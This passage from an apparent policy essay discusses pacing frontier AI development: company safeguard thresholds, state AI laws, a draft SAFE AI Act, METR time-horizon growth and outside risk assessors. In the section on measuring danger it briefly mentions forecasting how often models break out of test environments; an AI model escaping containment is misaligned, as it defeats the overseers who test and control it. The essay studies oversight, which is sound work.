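Companies already have thresholds that trigger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release once a model reaches "High" ability in areas such as hacking, and also during development once it reaches "Critical". The thresholds don't limit how fast a company may advance from one to the next.

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a company estimate how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but every company may think its rivals qualify as less cautious. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable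 safeguards.

State laws mostly produce information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| Rule | Main duties | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | Stronger safeguards at stated levels of ability | Only if the company holds a model back |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | None |
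| New York, from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | None |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some unintended actions by models | The government could limit how fast abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an adaptive speed limit. But it is only a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

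### Can the rules keep up?

On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. At this rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months.

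| Period | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait) | 1.09 times |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed wait) | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project's example for research models) | 5.7 times |
| 12 months (between annual audits) | 10 times |
| 18 months (before most of the SAFE AI Act starts) | 32 times |

The best public models reached about 27 hours in METR's November tests. Ten times that is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 32 times is about five months. These figures do not measure danger, because METR's tasks are mostly about software. But if the trend continues, an annual auditor would examine very different systems each time.

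The 18 months are also as long as the full-speed period in Gan's scenario. If companies reached the Automated Coder on the day Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, they could complete that period before the limits began. The hazard would have passed Gan's ceiling after about 13 months, and three-quarters of the total danger would have come in the last three months.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to act. Legislators could reduce the delay by writing a simple interim limit into the law, effective at once, and leaving the regulator to refine it. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose some form of pacing with very little preparation. The regulator could then review the limit on fixed dates and whenever time horizons double.

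### Who measures the danger and who can stop work

The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside assessors employee-level access to each company and averaging their estimates of that company's risk. METR already has such access at Anthropic, but the AI Futures Project notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* contains no numerical estimates of risk.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that such an estimate is right, just as the shuttle's safe launches were weak evidence of its safety. A company has an 89 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a year if its monthly risk is 1 per cent, and still a 69 per cent chance if it is 3 per cent. Assessors could instead forecast lesser events, such as how often models will break out of test environments, and publish how accurate their forecasts were. Repeating the planted-fault test on each new generation of models would also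 give a rough idea of whether safety research is keeping up.

This work needs money and staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also recommends new transparency laws for automated AI research.

Outside assessors cannot stop a company's work, but Amodei's principles and the SAFE AI Act would give the government power over that work, even before release. The government could abuse that power. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Fixed shares of computing power are a cruder measure of danger, but they apply to every company equally, so they are safer until assessors have earned some trust.

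### What rivals do

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. The lower end of Amodei's "year or two" might therefore be possible without China, but two years probably would not.

A shorter lead makes Gan's two promises harder to keep. If the rival needed six months to catch up instead of twelve, development could take only 24 months, and safety research would have to be at least 72 per cent (17.2/24) as productive as assumed.

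Pacing might reduce the American lead less than this suggests. American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead may just give China better models to steal. A slower pace would give American companies more time to improve their security and leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy.

A regulator unwilling to give up any of the lead can still take computing power from customers rather than from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that this could cut the scenario's risk from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying development. Customers would lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their services during the 18 months.
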